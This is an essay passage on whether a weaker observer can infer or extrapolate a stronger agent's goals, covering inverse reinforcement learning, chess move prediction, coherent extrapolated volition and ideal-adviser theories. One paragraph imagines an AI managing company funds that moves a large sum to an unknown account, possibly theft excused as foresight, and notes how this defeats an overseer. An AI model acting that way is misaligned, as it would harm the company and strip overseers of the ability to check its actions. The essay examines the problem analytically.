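Ann could assume that the player is less reliable. With β = 1, she would still favour the hypothesis that it wants to win by about 30 to 1 after three sacrifices, but she would stop favouring it after the twelfth. With any positive β, the sacrifices lead her towards the same wrong conclusion, only more slowly if β is lower. If she assumed that the player wanted to win and chose β to fit its moves, she would get β = 0, which means that the player moves at random.

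Choosing β well does help when an agent's errors really are random. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is especially harmful, and that learning it from data improves the inferences. But β can only represent how often the agent departs from the action the observer thinks is best, and Ann is wrong about which action that is. She also gets no warning of her mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the model of choice is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

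An observer can make a similar error when the agent knows less than the observer does. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention, who may fail to notice things on the road. A standard method assumes that drivers see everything, so the researchers let it explain their routes by adding a bonus for driving over ice. An observer using that method could conclude that drivers like ice when they had just not noticed it.

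### Allowing for foresight

Ann could correct her mistake by allowing that the player may see further than she does. Suppose she starts with an 89% probability that the player wants to win and sees only as far as she does, 10% that it wants to win and sees further, and 1% that it wants to lose. If a far-sighted player rates the sacrifice at 0.9, as Ben does, then after three sacrifices she will put about 91% on the player wanting to win, nearly all of it on the far-sighted explanation.

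She can also learn from results. If the player wins most of the games in which it gives up its queen, she should raise her estimate of 0.1. After enough games she would agree with Ben without having seen the attack. She can learn this way in chess because games finish and she can recognise the result.

Until Ann learns the results, allowing for foresight makes it harder for her to infer the player's goal from its moves. A far-sighted player who wants to win is exactly as likely to sacrifice its queen as a player who wants to lose, so the odds between these two explanations stay at 10 to 1 however many sacrifices she sees. To be consistent, she should also consider a far-sighted player who wants to lose and makes moves that look sound because it has seen that they fail. If she puts no limit on what the player might have seen, no move is evidence for either goal.

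Outside chess, assuming that the stronger agent knows best would let a bad agent excuse almost anything as foresight. Suppose an AI that manages a company's money moves a large sum into an account nobody has heard of. This could be a precaution or the start of a theft. An overseer who always assumes the AI knows best will have no grounds to object until the money is gone. But if she never trusts its judgment, she will block every good idea she hasn't had herself.

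One way to limit such excuses is to measure how much an observer has to assume. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider medical records that leave out things the doctor could see, so that good decisions look bad. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions optimal. If a small change is enough, the doctor probably saw something the record lacks. Choices that make sense only after large changes are harder to defend. But a chess player has no hidden information. Ann lacks the player's calculation, and she has no simple way to judge how much calculation it would be reasonable to credit the player with.

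Another approach replaces random noise with a model of limited planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models agents that plan a few steps, act, and then plan again. It infers their goals even when their plans fail. People can do this from an early age. At 18 months, children who see an adult fail at something will offer to help. But to use such a model, the observer has to simulate the agent's planning. Ann can imitate a player who plans two fewer moves ahead than she does, but not one who plans ten more.

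### Planner and reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that the difficulty would remain even if the observer had unlimited data. They assume she knows the agent's *policy*, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. They split the agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) is the policy the observer knows.

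Any reward function at all can be part of a pair that fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the known policy regardless. Applied to Deep Blue, Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions include these:

- Deep Blue wants nothing, and its planner would produce the same moves for any goal.
- It wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and takes whatever reward is available at once.
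- It wants to avoid exactly those moves, and always does what it wants least.
- It wants to lose, and always picks the moves that are worst for losing.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Legg does, by the length of the shortest program. Any planner and goal that together fit the behaviour can be used to generate the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three explanations in the list add almost nothing to the policy, so they are close to the minimum length. The fourth is the sensible account with two minus signs added, one on the goal and one on the planner, so it is about as simple. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that wants to win from one that wants to lose and is perfectly bad at it.

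(These results assume a reasonable programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account was a single character.)

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

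If all these pairs produce the same behaviour, an observer who only wants to predict what the agent will do next can ignore the differences between them, but those differences matter to somebody who wants to help the agent or to know what it would want if it reasoned better. For example, the man on the train has visited his mother for years and never his brother. He may not care about his brother, or he may care but put off visits that he expects to be painful. His visits fit both explanations. A clearer-headed version of him would go if he cares, but might not if he doesn't. So a predictor has to decide which of his habits are mistakes before extrapolating his preferences, and it can't work this out from his behaviour alone.

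Most methods also assume that an agent has a single goal and a fixed way of choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes this point about earlier work on modelling people. If the man reflects on the train and starts visiting his brother, such a method would have to treat either his old choices or his new ones as noise.

Yet people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share *normative assumptions* that nobody could have learned from observation alone, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a machine given a small set of such assumptions could learn the rest from data.

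If an agent is known to be stronger than the predictor, the predictor can fairly safely assume that it is good at getting what it wants. This rules out the explanation that Deep Blue is trying to lose. But different preferences can still fit the same competent behaviour. For example, any agent would count as perfectly competent if all it wanted was to do exactly what it does. More realistically, a competent AI that values money in itself may act just like one that wants money to get something else, until somebody offers it that other thing for free.

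### From one setting to another

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the observer more information. They assume that an AI acts as if it had a model of causes and effects and chose whatever was best for its goal according to that model. They also assume that the observer can see how well the AI achieves that goal, and that the AI's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where she has watched it. They then ask what she can infer about its choices in a new setting.

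One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the familiar setting, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The AI may still choose treatment 0, even though treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, because the other 60% of patients had a different blood pressure before, and nobody has seen how they respond to treatment once the drug has changed it.

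Treatment 1 helps the 40% of patients who already had that blood pressure and may help all, some or none of the rest, so its success rate with the new drug is between 0.4 and 1. For treatment 0, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. Without any data, the difference could have been anything from −1 to 1, so the observer has learned something from the AI's behaviour, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

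In this simple case, she can rule out a treatment d* only if the worst case for some other treatment d is better than the best case for d*:

P_d(recovery and z) > P_d*(recovery and z) + 1 − P(z)

Here z is the blood pressure that the new drug produces, and all the probabilities come from the familiar setting. If 90% of patients already had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, treatment 1 would succeed at least 90% of the time and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever this kind of test fails to rule out a choice, some model that fits all the data would make the AI favour that choice.

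An observer can narrow down the AI's possible preferences by watching it in several settings. But if she knows only that something about the patients will change, and not how, she can't rule out any preferences. She can also never tell from the AI's behaviour whether it believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. In their example, if the AI's beliefs about the familiar setting can be slightly wrong, it might think treatment 1 worse by as much as 0.55, up from 0.4. They also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something related to recovery instead of recovery itself. If a recovered patient counts as a success by the AI's own standard at least 90% of the time, the maximum is 0.64. If the observer doesn't know how closely the two are related, the maximum returns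 to 1 and she learns nothing from the data.

So an observer who knows what an AI wants may still be unable to predict its choices in a new setting, because she doesn't know what it believes. If the AI is right about the new setting, she can still expect the patients to do well without knowing which treatment they will get, as Vingean uncertainty suggests. But an AI with correct beliefs about the familiar setting may be wrong about the new one.

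### Learning from records of play

A predictor could instead learn directly from records of what players did, without inferring their goals. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested this with games from Lichess, a chess website. Every player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. The average was about 1,525, and one player in ten was above 2,000.

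*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* first tested how well strong chess programs predict human moves. Versions of Stockfish predicted between 33% and 41% of them, and Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. The paper then introduced Maia, a series of networks trained on human games, with one network for each band of ratings from 1,100 to 1,900 and 12 million games per band. A Maia network takes the position and the last few moves as input and predicts the move a human is most likely to play, without searching ahead.

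| Predictor | Rating of the players it predicted best | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, strongest version tested | 1,900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1,900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1,100 | 1,200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1,500 | 1,700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1,900 | 1,900 | 52.9% |

Playing chess well did not make a program good at predicting human moves, and letting Maia search ahead made its predictions worse. Every Maia network predicted at least 46% of moves at each rating level from 1,100 to 1,900, including the network trained only on games by players rated around 1,100. For players rated 1,900, the network trained on games at that level did up to seven percentage points better than that one. Accuracy fell for players rated above 1,900, where the training games ended.

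Later versions combined the separate networks. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network trained on 169 million games that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examined how the same network can imitate players of different levels, including their mistakes, when only the rating changes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newest version, Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves on a newer test, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for the best earlier system.

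Monroe and colleagues found that weak and strong chess players are hard to predict for different reasons. Weak players are inconsistent, and accuracy in predicting their moves seems to level off at around 50% whichever network is used. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves requires a better understanding of chess. Enlarging the network improved predictions several times more for strong play than for weak play.

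Monroe and colleagues also trained networks to predict the moves of the chess engine Leela, using games in which a version of Leela played itself and searched about 600 positions per move. Without searching, a small network matched the engine's choice in 58.5% of test positions. A much larger network, trained in the same way, surpassed the model whose games it had learned from.

Data on a stronger player's moves can therefore substitute for playing strength, because a network can learn from the results of a search it never carries out. The network still has to do some computation of its own to predict those moves, though. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Maia-3 made more use of its deeper layers when researchers raised the rating they gave it and changed nothing else.

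These networks predict moves without identifying a goal. Nearly everyone in the Lichess records was presumably trying to win, so the results don't show that a network could detect a player who wanted something else. The predictions also depend on having enough games. Maia-3's accuracy drops for games rated above 2,600, and Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the best players are harder to predict or whether a better model would keep improving. Games at that level are rare, and only 205 of the 884,049 positions in the test came from games rated above 2,850. Before computers overtook the world champion, no collection of games included any by a player stronger than every human.

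## Extrapolating a mind through successive improvements

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from people as they are now, because no improved humans exist to study. An AI would model a present mind, change the model in ways that count as improvements, and work out what the changed mind would want. It would know the original mind in detail, but the improved one only through the changes it had made.

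### How the extrapolation works

Yudkowsky calls the process that turns knowledge about Fred into an extrapolated preference a *dynamic*. Its input might include a complete readout of Fred's brain or a rougher model of his mind. Giving a process this name doesn't ensure that it finds what Fred would want. Yudkowsky remarks that somebody could give the name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

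Yudkowsky defines what the dynamic should calculate by describing an experiment that nobody would carry out. Someone inserts new knowledge into Fred's mind, has him sit and think for a year, or checks his opinions after he has grown up for another fifty years. The AI has to estimate the result, rather than project past trends in human opinion. Yudkowsky wants the question to have a factual answer so that the AI can treat it like any other uncertain matter of fact.

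"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV) takes its changes to a mind from a definition it calls poetic, in which CEV is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. For example, Fred knows more when he learns that the diamond is in box B. He thinks faster when he gives up an elaborate scheme for getting a banana with ropes and sticks, because with another week of thought he would have seen how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

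Making Fred more the person he wished he were is a bigger change. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The AI finds in its model of Fred's mind that he hates Steve, that protecting others is a rationalisation, and that he sincerely believes hatred is never a reason to kill. When the AI reduces the hatred in the model, the resulting Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve. "Grown up farther together" adds other people to the model, because Fred would turn out differently if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell than if he argued with his neighbours.

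Yudkowsky also says he is "arbitrarily" defining "thought faster" to include thinking smarter, including what Fred's present ways of thinking would produce with more neurons or computing power. This improvement has no obvious stopping point, so it could make Fred more intelligent than the AI, and the argument from lesser intelligence would then apply.

With enough computing power, the AI could get around the argument by running the model to see what the improved Fred concludes. The AI would then contain a working copy of him, like Ann with a second Deep Blue beside her.

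Yudkowsky doesn't expect an exact copy, because chance events at the quantum level would make the model diverge from the real person however much computing power the AI had. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, which raises an ethical problem, so he would require simulations that are not sentient. He admits that this could limit their accuracy and bias the answers to some moral questions, such as which simulations count as sentient. The AI therefore has to approximate, and the argument from lesser intelligence gives reason to doubt that it can approximate a more intelligent mind.

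### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky grades an extrapolated preference by how well the AI can predict it, whether it is consistent, and how far it lies from anything the present person could accept. He calls these three grades ad hoc and expected to replace them with something better.

*Spread* is the degree to which the preference is unpredictable. If Fred will certainly want a banana tomorrow, or certainly won't, there is no spread. If he has a 30% chance of wanting one, there is some spread, which may come from real randomness, from a fact the AI doesn't know, or from a calculation too long to finish. An improvement can reduce or increase spread. A man who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. But if he is unsure what kind of person he wants to be, that single doubt may make millions of his later decisions harder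 to predict.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Suppose Fred would complain indignantly if he didn't get a banana, but wouldn't want it if he did. The AI might predict both reactions with certainty and still have no way to give him what he wants.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the preference to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find the preference "blankly incomprehensible". Yudkowsky places Fred's change of heart about Steve at a medium distance. He suspects that people who could routinely alter their own minds would consider the distance short, and the change the same in kind as regretting the wrong box.

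The distance can be long even when the spread is small. An AI might be nearly certain that an improved Fred would want some particular thing that present-day Fred could never understand. But when the distance is long, neither Fred nor the people deciding whether to switch the system on can predict what the AI will come up with, though they can expect it to be incomprehensible.

The next step in CEV is to look for *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated preferences where these have little spread or muddle. Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be balanced by a strong and clear one held by 10%.

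### Predicting a stronger mind approximately

Yudkowsky expects the AI to predict abstract properties of the outcome and leave the details open. In his example, an approximate extrapolation makes the AI 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition in a perfect extrapolation. The AI might still have no idea whether a given person is among them. He also thinks some predictions need very little detail, and that even present-day people might get parts of the answer right by guessing from crude models.

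This answers the objection that the predictor is less intelligent, because lesser intelligence rules out only complete and exact prediction. Predicting a whole population also removes some errors, because wrong guesses about individuals tend to cancel out.

Other errors do not cancel. If each of the six billion people alive in 2004 had an independent 80% chance of agreeing with the proposition, the share who agreed would almost certainly fall within 0.002 percentage points of 80%. A range as wide as 78 to 82% must therefore come from uncertainty about something that affects everyone's answer, such as whether there is a good argument against the proposition that improved people would find. If the AI has failed to think of that argument, its forecasts for everyone will be wrong in the same direction, and its range will be in the wrong place without being any wider.

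As a second safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes that distance and spread should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than a warning against doing something. He imagines an 80% chance that humanity's extremely distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. This may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

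The rule limits the damage from a wrong prediction, but it doesn't make the distant selves any easier to predict, since the AI's 80% figure is the same in both cases. Protecting cheesecake unnecessarily would waste little, whereas mistakenly reorganising a civilisation around it would sacrifice a great deal. However, a mistaken warning does little harm only when people can easily do without whatever it forbids. Yudkowsky's list of common practices that later generations might regard as crimes includes not only keeping chimpanzees in cages but also sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools. A mistaken warning about schools could do as much harm as a mistaken instruction.

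It is also uncertain whether the rule belongs to CEV's starting design. In a passage added two days after the first draft, Yudkowsky moved his rules about coherence and influence to a list of things humanity might choose later. He worried they would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

His last safeguard is for the AI to stop rather than guess. If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way. He accepts that the whole project might end like this, with the finding that humanity can't be said to want anything. The safeguard is a sensible response to failed prediction, but it doesn't improve the prediction, and it works only if the AI can tell that it has failed.

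An AI measures spread with its own model, so it can miss disagreements that a better reasoner would see. Yudkowsky notes, while making a different point, that in 1800 even most American abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A forecaster of that time who extrapolated from everyone's opinions could have found that nearly all of them agreed, and reported little spread. The forecast would have included the later change of opinion only if the forecaster had foreseen its causes.

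Predicting in outline lets the AI get some of a stronger mind's conclusions right. Giving less weight to positive instructions makes certain mistakes less harmful, and refusing to guess makes a failure safe if the AI recognises it. None of these three safeguards protects the AI against a consideration that it hasn't thought of and doesn't know is missing.

### The order of the arguments

In 2008 a commenter called Marcello raised an objection to CEV that would hold even for a perfect predictor. The order in which people hear arguments, or their mood at the time, may affect which ones they come to trust. If so, the same person could go through the same improvements and reach different conclusions.

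Suppose Fred is deciding how to divide his help between his relatives and strangers in greater need. He now gives half the weight to need and half to closeness. There are two good arguments he hasn't heard, one for each side. When he already leans towards an argument's conclusion, or is evenly balanced, he finds the argument persuasive and moves half of the remaining way towards its conclusion. When he leans against the conclusion, he moves only a tenth of the way.

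| | Weight on need at the start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears the argument for need first | 50% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Hears the argument for closeness first | 50% | 25% | 32.5% |

Both Freds have now heard both arguments, but one favours the strangers about two to one, and the other favours his relatives by the same margin. They still don't agree if each keeps hearing the arguments in his original order: the weight on need settles at about 82% for one and 18% for the other.

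Real people are more complicated, and some of their disagreements must shrink as they learn more. Yudkowsky expects knowledge to remove disagreements that rest on wrong guesses about facts, and further thought to remove those that come from poor solutions to a problem. But Fred's two paths differ because of how he responds to arguments, not because of a factual mistake, so they would meet only if an improvement changed that response.

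CEV can account for this by treating order dependence as one more source of spread. If the AI tries both orders, it will see that Fred's conclusion is unpredictable and can leave the decision to him. This is adequate as long as the AI does try both. If a designer fixed one order in advance, perhaps because the arguments came from a catalogued library, the AI would produce a single clear answer with no sign that it depended on the order.

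Checking whether people agree might not expose the problem either. If everyone were like Fred, everyone would put strangers ahead of relatives after hearing the argument for need first, and relatives ahead of strangers after hearing the arguments in the opposite order. Yudkowsky allows searching a few versions of the dynamic for one that gives a coherent result, as long as somebody checks the answer. In this example both versions would give coherent results, so coherence gives no reason to choose one over the other.

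### Who decides what counts as wiser

The extrapolation needs a standard of improvement, and whoever supplies the standard affects the result. Yudkowsky would take it from the people whose wishes the AI is extrapolating. He rejects having the programmers write down what they think wisdom is, which he calls "taking over the world by proxy".

But if only a wiser Fred knows what wisdom is, the definition is circular, because the AI needs it to work out what a wiser Fred would say. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an invented word, noting that it is useless to ask people which definition of "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier. His solution is to ask the questions in sequence, starting from the present Fred. The AI first works out which definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster. It then extrapolates a Fred who is wiser by that definition, asks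 him for a new one, and repeats the process until the answer stops changing, keeping track of how far each version is from the present Fred.

This removes the circularity but makes the result depend heavily on the starting point. For example, Yudkowsky observes that a six-month-old baby's mind contains no wish to become an adult human. That expectation comes from the baby's genes and parents. An extrapolation that used only what was in the baby's mind might turn it into what he calls an autistic super-infant. He takes this as a reason to start with humanity as a whole and let the extrapolated majority decide how much each individual's own volition should count.

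Adults have opinions about how they would like to improve, but these can conflict as much as their other wishes. One option described in *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) is to let a person's present attitudes decide which process of reflection has authority over everything else they value. Those attitudes are then exempt from all criticism. But someone who endorses a way of reflecting, and then learns that it would make them give up something they cherish, may reasonably conclude that the way of reflecting is flawed.

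The alternative is to let the improved person judge the process that produced him. Carlsmith objects that this test is far too easy to pass. Anyone able to brainwash a man into wanting paperclips could probably also brainwash him into seeing it as an awakening. Adding checks doesn't obviously help, because there is no natural place to stop. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years of thought, one can always ask why not a hundred copies and a billion years.

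Yudkowsky's sequence lies between these alternatives, since Fred's present attitudes determine only the first step. It could still end with a Fred who approves of his own definition of wisdom, even though today's Fred would have rejected it. To know whether that would happen, the AI would have to predict how each intermediate Fred would judge the next, so an early mistake would change every later question the AI had to answer.

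### Ideal advisers

Peter Railton illustrates his ideal-adviser theory in *Moral Realism* (1986) with a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill far from home and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything relevant about his body and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, and in Railton's view that is why they are good for him.

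Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty, so the theory uses what he would want Lonnie to want in Lonnie's situation, rather than what he wants for himself. By the same rule, Fred's helper should predict the wiser Fred's wish that his earlier self have the diamond, and ignore the wiser Fred's wish for a library of his own.

A doctor could act as Lonnie-Plus, since one fact about dehydration is enough. The adviser's task is harder when it has to compare whole lives, such as a monk's and a soldier's. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how one mind could come to know what all those lives are like. Reading descriptions is not enough, because they can leave out what matters most about living in a certain way. So the adviser would have to live those lives, or something close to them.

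If the adviser lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish life, which may have its character partly because the person living it knows few alternatives. Someone who came to it with vivid memories of a hundred other lives would experience it differently. The adviser could instead forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then have to compare lives that each looked different from the inside, and Sobel doubts that there is one correct standpoint for comparing them.

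Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People need particular traits to appreciate particular lives, and a trait that lets someone feel the attraction of years of solitude may prevent them from feeling the attraction of constant company. An adviser able to appreciate every life would need incompatible traits. Even if she had them all, she would be so unlike the original person that it would be unclear why her wishes should have any authority for him.

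Railton has a good reply to part of this. An adviser doesn't need to know everything about every possible life to see that milk is bad for a dehydrated man, so the theory may work for ordinary choices even if it fails for the largest ones. An AI carrying out CEV could also avoid combining all the lives in one adviser. It could model one Fred who became a monk and another who became a soldier, and look for advice that both would give. But where they disagreed, it would need a rule for weighing the monk's opinion against the soldier's, and the theory of the ideal adviser was supposed to make such a rule unnecessary.

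Sobel also questions whether the adviser would still care about the person she advises. Many people say they would rather die than go on living after severe brain damage. A vastly improved Fred might see present-day Fred's life the same way, and want him dead for what he considers Fred's own good.

A defender could require the adviser to care about the original person and to judge his life by what that person is able to enjoy. This would make prediction easier, because the predictor would already know that the adviser's final preference is for Fred to do well by Fred's own standards, just as Ann knows that Deep Blue plays to win. But the theory began as an account of what doing well is. If it has to assume the answer to choose a suitable adviser, the adviser is useful mainly for working out how Fred can do well.

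The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders both go wrong by overlooking that idealization can play very different roles in a theory of this kind. The examples above support his point. Information about milk or diamonds corrects a choice of means. Reducing Fred's hatred of Steve changes something he wants, and enlarging his mind might change nearly everything he wants. Carlsmith suspects that the idea of an improved self appeals to people largely because they mistake it for the simple correction of means. If he is right, Lonnie's case gives little support to extrapolations that go as far as Yudkowsky's.

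### Experiences that change preferences

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines someone who has a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they tell her that it is wonderful and that no human can understand what it is like. She can't find out without becoming a vampire herself, which would also change what she cares about. Paul thinks some real choices, including whether to have a first child, have the same structure.

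This needn't be a serious obstacle for an ordinary forecast. A predictor that could never have a child can study what thousands of parents said before and after having one, and learn how often people like this woman were glad and perhaps what distinguished those who weren't. Several of Paul's critics have defended relying on this kind of evidence. An extrapolation of improved humans can't use it, because there are no earlier cases.

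Even good evidence about how people feel after a change might not show whether the change was an improvement. Suppose everyone who becomes a vampire is delighted. They may have discovered something valuable, or the change may only make people like whatever they have become. In a less exotic example from Carlsmith, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and would do the same to him, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If he read it, he would think he had seen the truth about life, but before reading it he considers it close to brainwashing.

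A predictor could perfectly forecast both of this man's futures, as the egoist who has read the novel and the altruist who hasn't, and still not know what he "would want" in CEV's sense. It would have to decide whether reading the novel counts as learning something, which it seems to under "knew more" but not under "more the people we wished we were".

Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they would become, since they can't compare the two lives directly. This might suit someone deciding whether to become a parent, but it is of little use to an AI that is supposed to act for people who haven't chosen to make that discovery and may never make it.

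### Many improved selves

These choices would make no difference if every reasonable route led to the same result. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously but sees no guarantee of it. He argues that if a person with imperfect knowledge can't learn from facts about the world what to value for its own sake, a person with perfect knowledge can't either. Someone who knew everything would still have to settle the conflicts between their own wishes.

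Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with "galaxy Joe", an improved version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, carrying out a computation that ordinary Joe has no concepts for. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, the nearest short answer is no. Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance between the two is very long. If the improved self is the standard of value, Joe ought to defer to galaxy Joe. Carlsmith concludes that no fact obliges him to. A person can treat his many possible improved selves as advisers, but he has to choose for himself how far to trust any of them.

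In the earlier examples, the AI could be wrong about what an improved Fred would want because it wasn't clever enough to foresee his conclusion. If Carlsmith is right, even an AI that could foresee the conclusion of every possible improved Fred couldn't identify one of them as *the* improved Fred, because there would be no fact about which one he was.

Differences between people add to the differences within each one. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know whether every cell could end up switched off on a very large board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argued in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people shouldn't count on most of humanity converging on the right moral view and being motivated to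 act on it, even after much reflection. They place more hope in bargains between people who still disagree.

Defenders of CEV can accept much of this. Under the proposal, the AI acts where extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they don't, so it doesn't need agreement about everything. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later post by Yudkowsky, describes the aim as superposing humanity's possible reflective equilibria and choosing whatever has the most coherent support across them, so the AI never has to find the one correct endpoint. Some defenders say they would even accept an endpoint drawn at random from those a reasonable process could reach, since nearly all of them would be far better than what an AI indifferent to people would do.

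That defence is persuasive if the possible endpoints are all acceptable to the people who exist now, which depends on how far the extrapolation goes. A person who thinks a little longer and knows a little more will probably keep most of his values, and those are already coherent enough to guide a life. Different routes may lead to different values only after much more improvement. Stopping early would therefore reduce the disagreement between endpoints and keep the improved humans predictable to an AI. But it would also miss whatever people could learn only by going further, and Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to go far enough to discover which of today's ordinary practices are terrible wrongs.

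The points on which all the routes agree are still informative. Carlsmith is confident that none of his remotely plausible improved selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call those things mistakes without deciding which self to follow. An AI could rule them out on the same grounds, as Fred's helper ruled out a solar system of paperclips. It could not settle the question of the puppies and the mirrors this way, because the possible selves disagree about it.

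## When the stronger agent thinks in concepts the predictor lacks

Ann can't tell which move Deep Blue will make, but she can list every legal move, so her list always includes the right one. If she had more time or knew more about chess, she would assign better probabilities to the same moves. A predictor has a different problem when the stronger agent has a richer *ontology*, the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world and state its goals. The predictor may then be unable to write down the preference it is supposed to predict, so it can't assign that preference a probability. At most it can reserve some probability for "something I have no idea of".

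Fred's helper was missing a fact, but could state both possibilities before looking in the boxes. A predictor that knew enough physics could in principle describe any outcome as an arrangement of particles. But it would have no reason to pick out the arrangement the stronger agent wants, because it wouldn't recognise the pattern that makes that arrangement desirable.

### Ants and their humans

Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on AI ethics. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans who serve them. The ants can ask only for things they have concepts for, such as bridges and protection from anteaters.

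In the first memoir, the humans build the bridges and spear the anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans carry on, because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. They are doing everything the ants asked, but the ants have no concept of infection, so they couldn't have asked for help against it.

Giving the humans a goal and letting them choose the means can also go badly for the ants. In the second memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants. The ants would think this worse than having no humans at all, but they couldn't have forbidden it in advance, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual stories about paperclips, in which people can at least see what went wrong.

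The next four memoirs try safer rules:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Study the world, but help the ants only in the old ways | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants, and the colonies collapse anyway |
| Tell the ants things, but not intervene | The ants learn where food and predators are, but can't grasp what an infection is |
| Act on their theories, but only in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away from the colony, but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
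| Do anything that leaves the anthill as it is | They expand through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, but can never take a colony with them |

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has given up asking them about such things and instead infers their preferences from their behaviour, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed, though its members disagree about this.

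The Council is doing for ants what CEV would do for people. Its members are far more intelligent than any ant, but that doesn't guarantee they can work out what the ants would want, because the ants' wishes may not extend to spaceships at all. Conitzer doubts that the question is even meaningful, since an ant that could understand the options would have to be a different kind of creature. The Council might simply maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting mainly on its own view of what is good for ants.

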